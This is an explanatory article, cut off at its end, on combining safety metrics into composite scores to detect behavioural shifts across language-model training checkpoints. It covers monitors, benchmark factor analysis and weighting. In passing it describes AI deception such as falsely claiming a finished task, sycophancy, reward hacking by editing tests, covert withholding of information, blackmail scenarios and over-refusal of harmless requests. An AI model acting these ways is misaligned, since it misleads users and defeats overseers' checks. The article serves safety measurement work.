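# Composite metrics for detecting changes in model safety across training checkpoints

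## Why combine several safety measurements taken during training?

A composite safety score combines several measurements of how an AI model behaves into one number. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can compute this score repeatedly during training to find out whether the model has become more or less safe. A consumer price index similarly combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol into one figure that can be tracked from month to month.

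Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Every so often the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so the developer can load it, ask it questions and compare its answers with those of an earlier copy, the baseline checkpoint.

A safety metric is a number that summarises one safety-relevant behaviour on a set of test prompts, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Few developers have the staff to read every answer, so a judge, usually another language model, grades them. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, gave each of their models 240 unfinished sentences, collected three completions per sentence, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score all 720 from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. They compared Haiku with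 a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 completions. The two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though Haiku repeated its own score 94% of the time when it graded the same answer again. Such a judge is good enough for comparing checkpoints as long as the developer uses the same one for both, because switching judges could change the scores even if the model had not changed.

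A composite score combines several such metrics, called its components. Its purpose is to detect a shift, meaning a real change in behaviour between two checkpoints rather than a change only in the measured number.

### Behaviour can change while the training loss looks fine

Developers already watch one number throughout training, the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, where a finished model gets further training on a smaller set of examples, the loss measures only how badly the model predicts the text of those examples. If the examples are all about arithmetic, the loss can be the same whether or not the model still refuses dangerous requests.

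Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples disrupted refusals. More than 52% of harmful requests then succeeded, even with the examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), task accuracy kept rising over many passes through the training data while safety got worse. When one eight-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on a harmful dataset, its compliance rose from close to zero to nearly 100% within 20 passes. The trend was the same but milder for mathematics and code.

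A developer who monitors only the training loss can miss many dangerous checkpoints. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as giving risky financial advice, produces harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned four open models of seven to nine billion parameters, measured them every ten steps, and labelled a checkpoint dangerous if a judge found more than 6% of its answers misaligned. A monitor that used only the training loss missed 102 of the 217 dangerous test checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 251 safe ones. The models were small and the runs were short, so the exact error rates will not carry over to a frontier model.

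Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest why the loss does so badly. They trained models to write insecure code and tracked both skill at the task and misalignment outside it. In the seven cases where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before it became detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached that level by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned afterwards. The behaviour therefore changed while the task curve was almost flat, when a developer has least reason to look. But when they trained models on reckless medical advice, which is much closer to what their safety test measures, misalignment appeared early, as the models learned the task.

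In reinforcement learning, too, the training metrics can look good while safety fails to improve. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the main metric is the reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared three methods of restoring a model's safety. The method with the highest average training reward (0.855, against 0.793 and 0.784) brought no improvement on held-out tests when the safety guardrail included in the model's context during training was removed. That method also trained on far more prompts, which confounds the comparison. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), which trained a separate guard model to check an AI agent's actions, found that unsafe outcomes became more frequent again late in the run, after the thirteenth pass through the data, although the losses stayed low.

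### What OpenAI does with its measurements

Most of these experiments are academic, but the largest developers also take such measurements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares leading AI companies' safety policies, lists the usual times for evaluation as before deployment, during training and after deployment.

In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI says it tracks misalignment flags, which are alerts from monitoring, across training steps during reinforcement learning. It looks for behaviours that are emerging and for old problems that have returned. The flags prompt investigations into how training contributed to the behaviour, and they inform decisions about "whether to continue, modify, or pause a run". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with probes that read a model's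 internal activity, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent and finally human responders.

A count of flags, unlike a safety metric run on a fixed set of prompts, depends on the tasks in the training run. If those tasks get harder in the second week, the count may rise with no change in the model's dispositions. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that changing tasks and settings complicate comparisons, that rare failures can take long observation to find, and that monitors miss things. The company therefore also tracks results on fixed test sets across model generations. These sets cover, among other failures, getting around restrictions, misleading users, destructive or unauthorised actions, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. (Models can sometimes recognise such tests, a problem discussed in a later section.) The post gives no formula for combining these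 results into one score, and OpenAI bases its decisions on a broader body of evidence than fixed tests.

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). A security incident and the new model's hacking ability prompted the pause, not a drop in a safety score. But OpenAI has since moved toward making evidence a condition of continuing training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour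 throughout training and accepting slower releases as a result.

A developer in this position can mistakenly halt an expensive run because a measurement changed by chance, or keep training a model that has become less safe.

### Sampling error, false alarms and power

Suppose a model fails on 10% of all possible prompts of a certain kind. A developer who tests it on 100 of them could easily count 7 or 13 failures instead of 10. This variation is sampling error, and it arises because the prompts are a finite selection and the model's answers are partly random. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an example of this randomness, in which a model given the same harmful prompt twice refused and scolded the user one time and made racist remarks about international students the other.

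Suppose the developer declares a shift if the later checkpoint fails on 15 or more of 100 prompts. If the true failure rate is still 10%, the developer will declare a shift about 7% of the time even though there is none. This probability is called the false alarm rate. If the true rate has risen to 15%, the developer will detect the shift about 54% of the time. This probability is called the statistical power for a shift of that size. Requiring 17 failures lowers the false alarm rate to 2%, but it also lowers the power to 33%. With this metric and 100 prompts, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

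A test with low statistical power can miss a real change, so it is easy to mistake a non-significant result for evidence of safety. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its answers showed no statistically significant loss of alignment compared with a model trained on secure code. Some of the checkpoints that met this criterion may well have been misaligned already, but too slightly for the test to detect.

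Testing on more prompts reduces sampling error, but it does less to reduce checkpoint noise, the variation from one checkpoint to the next that reflects no lasting change in behaviour. In an exploratory run in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the rate of unsafe answers at five successive checkpoints was 18.3%, 21.4%, 19.7%, 17.6% and 16.3%. The first two checkpoints alone would suggest that safety was getting worse, but the rate at the fifth was lower than at the first.

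### What a single number gains and loses

Measuring several behaviours is useful because they don't always get worse together. Schreiber and Goldstein tested both alignment and truthfulness, and 15 of their combinations of model and training run got significantly worse on at least one of the two tests. Only five got worse on both. A developer using just the alignment test would have missed eight of the 15. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* similarly says that refusal rates are insufficient as the only measure of alignment.

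But several metrics could simply sit next to each other on a dashboard. There are two reasons for going further and combining them.

Averaging several metrics can reveal a decline that is too small to detect in any one of them. If five metrics each get worse by two points, each change might be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Their average also gets worse by two points, but it has less sampling error because the errors in the individual metrics partly cancel. With separate prompts and equal errors, the average of five metrics has less than half the sampling error of any one of them. Metrics do sometimes get worse together. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which screen requests for harmful content, on harmless data. The share of attacks that got through rose on all four benchmarks, by between 3.2 and 13.0 percentage points, and the overall share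 rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

The other reason to combine measurements is that the developer then makes only one decision per checkpoint. Five separate tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, will produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time if their errors are independent. Over 20 checkpoints, that is 100 decisions and around five expected false alarms, even if the model has not changed. Stricter thresholds would fix this, but they would also make real changes harder to detect.

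Averaging several metrics can also hide changes in individual ones. If the deception rate rises by ten points and four other rates stay the same, the average rises by only two points. Opposite changes can also cancel, so a model that has become more deceptive and less sycophantic may get the same score as before.

Nghiem and colleagues found that information was lost in this way when they combined measurements of a model's internal activity, rather than failure rates. They tracked seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and also reduced the seven to a position on a single axis. Two Llama runs ended at nearly the same position on that axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. A monitor that used only the single axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, while the best monitor that used all seven readings missed 1.8%. The better monitor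 also produces a single number, a predicted rate of misaligned answers, so the method of combining the readings matters. It had learned from labelled examples which combinations of the seven readings are associated with danger.

### Five failure rates at two checkpoints

In a hypothetical example, a developer measures five behaviours at a baseline checkpoint and again at a later checkpoint from the same training run.

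- Harmful compliance is doing what a harmful request asks, for instance supplying working instructions for a weapon.
- Deception is misleading the user, and a common form, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), is pretending to have completed a task.
- Sycophancy is telling users what they would like to hear, such as agreeing that a wrong answer is right because the user proposed it.
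- Reward hacking is earning a high score by a route that nobody intended, as when a coding agent edits the tests so that a broken program passes.
- Over-refusal is turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, like a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

Each metric uses 500 prompts that no other metric uses. All five metrics are failure rates, so a lower value is safer for each.

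| Metric | Baseline checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Failures out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 4% | 6% | 20 → 30 |
| Deception | 6% | 8% | 30 → 40 |
| Sycophancy | 20% | 23% | 100 → 115 |
| Reward hacking | 10% | 13% | 50 → 65 |
| Over-refusal | 8% | 5% | 40 → 25 |

The rates are invented but plausible. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found covert actions in 13% of tests of o3 and 8.7% of tests of o4-mini. Training against the behaviour then reduced both rates to below 0.5%.

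Four of the rates in the table rose by two or three points each, and over-refusal fell by three. Taken alone, the fall in over-refusal is an improvement, and in a plain average it offsets part of the other changes. It could also have the same cause as the rise in harmful compliance, since a model that has become more willing to comply with any request will refuse fewer harmless requests and fewer harmful ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) counts both refusing too little and refusing too much as drift from a model's original safety policy.

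The largest change in the table is 15 answers out of 500. Has the model changed?

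## Do different safety metrics measure the same thing?

The answer depends partly on how the five failure rates are related. If the rise in harmful compliance and the fall in over-refusal have the same cause, the table contains fewer than five separate pieces of evidence.

Researchers look for overlap between safety metrics by running many models through many benchmarks (published sets of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers) and checking which scores rise and fall together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such analysis of safety benchmarks so far. The researchers gave 192 chat models 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks and collected one answer per prompt from each model. The models ranged from open ones with one billion parameters to commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

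### The item response model

The simplest summary of a model's answers is a percentage, but a percentage treats all prompts alike. Nearly every model refuses some harmful requests, while other requests split the field. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, takes these differences into account. It treats each model as a test-taker and estimates the model's ability together with two properties of every prompt. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model *m* gives the rewarded answer to prompt *j* is

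P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j (θ_m − b_j)))

Here θ_m is the model's ability. The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a model has an even chance of giving the rewarded answer, and the discrimination a_j sets how steeply that chance rises around this point. If a prompt's discrimination is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the prompt's difficulty gives the rewarded answer 73% of the time, and a model one unit below gives it 27% of the time. If the discrimination is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the prompt separates the two models far better.

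The word "ability" can be misleading here. High ability on a benchmark of harmful requests only means that the model refuses many of them.

A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, by searching for the values that best explain the observed answers. This is harder with language models than with school pupils, because there are thousands of prompts and fewer than 200 test-takers, and some discriminations come out absurdly high by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this by fitting the model to two halves of their sample separately. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. After the researchers added a statistical penalty on extreme values, the prompts kept 68%. (The same estimates also allow much shorter tests, which a later section discusses.)

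### One, two or three factors

The researchers fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability scores. They then ran a factor analysis on these scores, using the 134 models that had a valid grade on every prompt.

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations between benchmark scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. If pupils' marks in algebra, geometry and statistics all correlate strongly, a latent factor, meaning an unobserved trait such as mathematical talent, might account for all three. The analysis searches for a few factors that would reproduce the whole table and gives each benchmark a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the benchmark's score rises or falls with that factor.

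One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Adding a factor always raises this percentage, so the researchers also measured how well each solution reproduced the correlations. The one-factor solution had an error index of 0.32, well above the usual limit of 0.06. On a second index, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97.

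| Benchmark | What it tests | What grades the answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | refusal strictness (reversed) |
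| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | text-similarity model | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | search for set phrases | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | contextual harm in health questions | search for set phrases | contextual harm |

The third factor is less certain than the other two. One standard method for choosing the number of factors retained only two, and so did one criterion in a separate analysis of the individual answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues so treat "at least two" as the firm result, but they use three because the third adds some structure. They also say that the factor names summarise the pattern of loadings and still need validation.

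The three groups in the table also line up exactly with how the answers were graded, which is another reason for caution. AdvBench falls in the same group as the only other benchmark graded by phrase search, even though it is an ordinary collection of harmful requests and would be expected to fall with HarmBench. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that grading can have this effect. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and, for a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, tested what predicts a high correlation between two benchmarks. A shared scoring format predicted it about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and every other format, a shared subject no longer raised the correlation. Some of what looks like a third dimension of safety may therefore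 come from the grading method.

### What the correlations mean for a single score

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so either one accounts for about 79% of the variance in the other (0.89 squared). Adding SORRY-Bench therefore gives a developer who already runs HarmBench little new information about how models differ. An equally weighted average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and TruthfulQA would also give refusal two thirds of the weight. Running both refusal benchmarks can still be worthwhile because the extra prompts reduce sampling error.

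Both correlate negatively with the over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks, so a model that starts refusing more of everything scores higher on the first two and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, and a plain average hides much of the change. The average correlation among the three is −0.18. Reversing the over-refusal score raises the average correlation to 0.78. The composite then tracks strictness well, but a model that refused every request would get the top score. The next section covers how to choose the orientation and weights.

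The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. If the two change in opposite directions, the changes can cancel in a single score. Individual benchmarks can still be correlated. AHB, which disguises harmful requests in unusual literary styles, has a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA.

Other studies also find little sign of a general safety trait. Desai and colleagues confirm the strong inverse relation between refusal and over-refusal, but they find that benchmarks with the same safety label often correlate weakly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked twelve recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four tests of AI agents. The four rankings agreed no better than random orderings, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Close variants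 of the same test do agree. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), correlations among nine benchmarks were mostly low, except among three that all used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

Low correlations don't rule out a composite. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs that need not be correlated. A low total is a reason to examine the baby, whatever the cause. A safety composite can similarly serve as an overall count of things going wrong, but it shouldn't be read as a measurement of one underlying property.

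These findings only partly show whether the five failure rates in the example measure the same thing. Harmful compliance and over-refusal very probably lie on one axis, and both moved toward less strictness. But none of the eight benchmarks in the factor analysis tests sycophancy or reward hacking, and TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, not whether a model misleads a user about whether a task is finished.

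### Correlation across models and correlation within a run

All of these correlations come from comparing different models, but a developer during a training run needs to know which metrics move together as one model changes. The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow typists, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more.

The difference is easier to see if one splits a measurement into parts. Write the score of model *m* on metric *k* at checkpoint *t* as

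s_k(m, t) = L_k(m) + C_k(m, t) + e_k(m, t)

where L is the model's true level at the baseline checkpoint, C is the real change since then, and e is the error, made up of sampling error and checkpoint noise. When researchers compare models from many developers, most of the differences come from L. Companies train on different data and have different policies on what to refuse, and a company that wants a cautious model will usually get one that is cautious on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench alike. Within a single run L is a constant and drops out of every comparison. What remains is C, the shift that the developer wants to detect, and e, which gets in the way.

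Correlations in C determine whether several metrics get worse together, while correlations in e determine how much noise an average removes. Two benchmarks can correlate at 0.89 across models and still have independent sampling errors, because they use different prompts. So we can't simply use the 0.89 to calculate how well a composite will detect a shift.

Even across models, a correlation depends on which models are in the sample. In *BenchScope* (2026), two capability benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for multi-step reasoning, correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 across a selection of 188 better-known ones. Small samples make this worse. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.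 When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A training run with seven saved checkpoints gives a developer no more data than one of these seven-model samples.

There is little direct evidence on how safety metrics correlate within a training run. The most detailed is in *Safety for Whom?*, where López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political persuasion and saved a checkpoint after each of up to twelve passes through the data. At each checkpoint, one judge measured the share of answers to harmful prompts that were unsafe, and a second judge measured the share of the same answers that were refusals. In 22 runs where both rates moved by ten points or more on average, the within-run correlation between them was about −0.99. In two other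 groups of runs, eight runs in total, neither rate moved by much more than a point, and the correlation averaged only −0.29 in one group and −0.53 in the other.

The −0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both judges graded the same answers and any two quantities that drift steadily over twelve checkpoints will correlate strongly. The researchers attribute the low correlations to the rates being stuck near their limits, which left no variation for the judges to agree on. A developer who estimated correlations while the model was changing little could therefore conclude that two metrics are nearly unrelated, then see them move together once the model changed substantially.

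The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal appears within individual training runs. In one of the Qwen runs, four passes through the data cut unsafe answers on three general benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous from 2% to 74%. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) finds the same pattern between stages of training, with instruction tuning making models harder to attack but more prone to over-refusal.

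But the strength of the trade-off depends on the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues compared runs with and without added examples of harmless political questions, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one. Adding the examples lowered over-refusal on new questions of this kind from 33% to 4%, and refusal of their harmful counterparts from 92% to 88%. A correlation estimated from one run may therefore not hold in the next if the data mix is different.

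Metrics that ought to measure the same behaviour can also diverge during training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models and tested them after each of five passes. One judge scored the answers for harmful content and another for compliance with the request. For the smallest model, a one-billion-parameter Llama, harmfulness often fell between the first pass and the fifth while compliance rose overall. The two measures agreed better in the larger models. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on school mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests, although the same judge graded both.

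Schreiber and Goldstein found that alignment and truthfulness usually did not get worse together, which is consistent with truthfulness and refusal being nearly independent across models. However, they compared only end results on two tests. The two studies with repeated measurements used small open models and at most a dozen checkpoints per run, and neither did a factor analysis within a run. A composite would matter most for large reinforcement learning runs, but it is still unknown whether deception, sycophancy and reward hacking rise together in those runs. A developer would have to estimate this from its own earlier runs.

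### Safety metrics that track capability

A model's general capability could also link safety metrics to one another. The standard reference on this is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It took the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. This component captured about 71% of the variance and served as a capability score. The paper then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, after orienting each one so that higher meant safer.

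Scores on several of these benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores how well a model's replies match human preferences. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on such tests and present them as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. TruthfulQA is also one of the two benchmarks that define the truthfulness factor above, so that factor may partly reflect models' factual knowledge.

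More capable models did worse, however, on sycophancy (−0.67) and on MACHIAVELLI (−0.50), a set of text adventures that records harmful and power-seeking choices. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that tests of moral knowledge track capability, while tests of behavioural tendencies often don't. They also showed that the correlation can depend heavily on the formula. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 0.96, and another at only 0.20.

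Their models are now more than two years old, but later work broadly supports the distinction. Desai and colleagues find that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, in some cases negatively. BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported bias test, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias tests. On tests of what models do, the link with capability is weaker or unstable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether AI agents choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Wang and colleagues tested whether models avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones did worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models, and the samples are too small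 to tell whether the two correlations really differ.

This matters for monitoring because capability usually rises during training. If a composite includes a metric like TruthfulQA, the model's growing knowledge can raise the score and hide a decline in something else, such as honesty towards users. Rising capability can also lower a safety score. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores how much of the task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Wang and colleagues point out that its safety score therefore mixes refusal with incompetence. An agent that became more skilled during training would score as less safe even if it were no more willing to do harm.

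Damage to a model's general abilities can also distort safety measurements. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it began to answer safety prompts with single letters too. The judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. At the checkpoint with the best task accuracy, the measured rate of harmful answers was 49%, compared with 27% for the original model. The researchers recommend measuring the answers' coherence as well as their safety.

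The capability correlations, like the others, mostly come from comparing finished models and may be stronger or weaker within a single training run. A developer can check by tracking a few capability metrics alongside the safety metrics, without including them in the composite. In the example, reward hacking may have risen because the model became more inclined to cheat, or because it became a better programmer and found loopholes it had missed. Either would be a real change in behaviour. To help distinguish these causes, the developer could give both checkpoints the same coding tasks with the loopholes closed and compare their ordinary programming skill.

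## How are several metrics turned into one score?

To turn the five failure rates into one number, a developer has to choose which direction of each metric counts as safer (its orientation), what units to measure it in, how much weight to give it, and how to combine the results. A common choice is a weighted average, which follows the formula

S(t) = Σ_k w_k o_k x_k(t) / c_k

Here x_k(t) is the value of metric *k* at checkpoint *t*. The orientation o_k is +1 or −1, c_k is the unit, and the weights w_k add up to 1. The simplest version is a plain average of the five failure rates, with every o_k and c_k set to 1 and every w_k set to one fifth. This average rises from 9.6% to 11.0%, so by this measure the model has become slightly less safe.

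### Orientation and the fall in over-refusal

Four of the five rates rose, by a total of ten points, and over-refusal fell by three points, so the average rose by 1.4 points. If over-refusal had stayed at 8%, the average would have risen by 2.0 points.

Whether the three points should count in the model's favour depends on the purpose of the score. If the score measures how well the model behaves overall, the offset is intended, because refusing a harmless request is a failure and fewer failures are better. But if the developer wants to know whether training has loosened the model's refusals, the fall in over-refusal is evidence of a problem, and its sign has to be reversed. With over-refusal subtracted instead of added, the same ten measurements give a composite that goes from 6.4 to 9.0, a rise of 2.6 points.

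The reversed score counts every drop in over-refusal as a worsening, even one the developer worked to achieve. The alternative is to leave over-refusal out of the score and report it beside the score. The average of the other four rates then rises from 10.0% to 12.5%, and over-refusal is shown separately as falling from 8% to 5%. This seems the better default for monitoring a training run, because it requires no guess about why over-refusal fell.

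Components that move in opposite directions also make a composite harder to measure with a short test, because they cancel and leave little shared signal to detect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 prompts, chosen adaptively for each model, could reproduce the ranking of models on a full composite. When they averaged two refusal benchmarks and an over-refusal benchmark without adjustment, the short and full rankings correlated at 0.79. Reversing the over-refusal score raised this to 0.96. On the composite of all eight benchmarks, with prompts picked at random, the same reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their more sophisticated methods of choosing prompts achieved.

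A developer who wants refusal and over-refusal in one number has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that the score also depends on the mix of test prompts, since a test favors permissive models if most of its requests are harmless and cautious models if most are harmful.

The weight given to each metric can change which model scores higher. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 harmless or permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, each run ten times. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the others, while Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and helped with 98.4%. A plain average of the two rates, which the system card lists in separate columns, puts Mythos 5.1 ahead by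 2.7 points. But that average assumes that half of all requests are malicious. If the share were below about 16% and the rates were weighted to match, Opus 5 would score higher.

### What the units make the score mean

With raw rates, one point always means one more failure per hundred prompts, which is easy to explain and lets the developer compare scores months apart. However, a rise in harmful compliance from 4% to 6% counts for less than a rise in sycophancy from 20% to 23%, although the first is a relative increase of 50% and the second of 15%.

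Dividing each change by its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, gives different results. For a failure rate *p* on *n* prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the two checkpoints' errors are independent, the standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Metric | Change (points) | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
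|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | +2 | 1.4 | +1.5 |
| Deception | +2 | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | +3 | 2.6 | +1.2 |
| Reward hacking | +3 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| Over-refusal | −3 | 1.6 | −1.9 |

In these units, the change in over-refusal is the largest of the five and cancels more than a third of the others' total. The composite now measures the strength of the evidence for a change instead of its size, which suits the tests for shifts described in the next section.

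A metric's influence on the score also depends on the number of test prompts. If the developer used 2,000 sycophancy prompts instead of 500, the standard error would halve, and the same three-point rise would count as 2.3 units instead of 1.2. Sycophancy would then have twice the influence on the score, even though it had not become more dangerous.

The developer can also divide the change in a metric by the metric's standard deviation across earlier checkpoints, which includes checkpoint noise as well as sampling error. The score then measures how unusual the change is for this run. In the exploratory run from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the five successive rates lay between 16.3% and 21.4%. Their standard deviation is about two points, so a three-point rise would count as 1.5 units. Five checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.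 If the model was already drifting during those checkpoints, the drift inflates the standard deviation and makes later changes seem less unusual. A behaviour that has never occurred has a standard deviation of zero, so the developer has to set a minimum standard deviation before dividing.

Min-max scaling places each model between the best and the worst of a pool:

scaled value = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

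*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses this formula for a composite of capability benchmarks, taking the minimum and maximum over all the models it evaluates. The result is a position within the pool, which can be useful for ranking models at one point in time but is a poor choice for comparing checkpoints. If the pool contains only the two checkpoints in the example, every metric becomes 0 at one checkpoint and 1 at the other. The average failure score then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and would do so even if each rate had changed by only a tenth of a point.

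Scaling metrics against fixed limits keeps a model's score the same when other models join or leave the comparison. *Seclens* (2026), a test of how well language models find security flaws in software, converts several of its lower-is-better measurements to 1 − min(v/c, 1), where *v* is the measured value and *c* is a cap chosen in advance. With a cap of 25%, harmful compliance of 4% would become 0.84 and 6% would become 0.76. Choosing the cap takes judgement, because all values above it count as equally bad. With the same 25% cap, sycophancy rates of 26% and 60% would both score zero.

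### Equal weights and double counting

Equal weighting can mean giving each metric the same weight or giving each prompt the same weight. *RePolicy* (2026), which tests safeguards that flag unsafe behaviour by AI agents, computes a score on each of six benchmarks and gives each benchmark one sixth of the total, whatever its size. Its evaluation program also records a pooled score from the summed counts of right and wrong verdicts, which gives larger benchmarks more weight. In the running example, the two methods give the same result because every metric has 500 prompts. With 2,000 sycophancy prompts and the same failure rates, the equal-weight average would still rise from 9.6% to 11.0%, but the pooled rate would rise from 13.5% to 15.5%, because half of all prompts would now test sycophancy.

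Leaving a metric out of a score is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which describes a content moderation model, reports two averages for the same adversarial test, one of which excludes spam. It advises readers to look at the separate results as well.

Omissions can also happen by accident. *Seclens* divides by the total weight of whichever measurements are available, which is sensible for comparing models on one fixed set of data, but a developer who did this during training could be badly misled. If the sycophancy test crashed at the later checkpoint, the average of the remaining four rates would be 8.0%, which would look like an improvement on the baseline's 9.6%. However, the baseline average for those same four metrics was 7.0%, so they actually got worse. The developer should therefore compute both scores using only the components measured at both checkpoints.

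Weighting every metric equally also counts a behaviour twice if two metrics measure it. To avoid this, a developer can average related metrics first and then average the groups. The capability composite in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* does this with two groups, general and specialised benchmarks, each worth half. But grouping metrics by subject can mislead when one metric in a group improves as another worsens. If the developer grouped harmful compliance with over-refusal, the group's average would fall from 6.0% to 5.5%, and the model would appear to have become safer on refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately wherever the data distinguish them, and justifying the weights of any total.

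### Weights from the data

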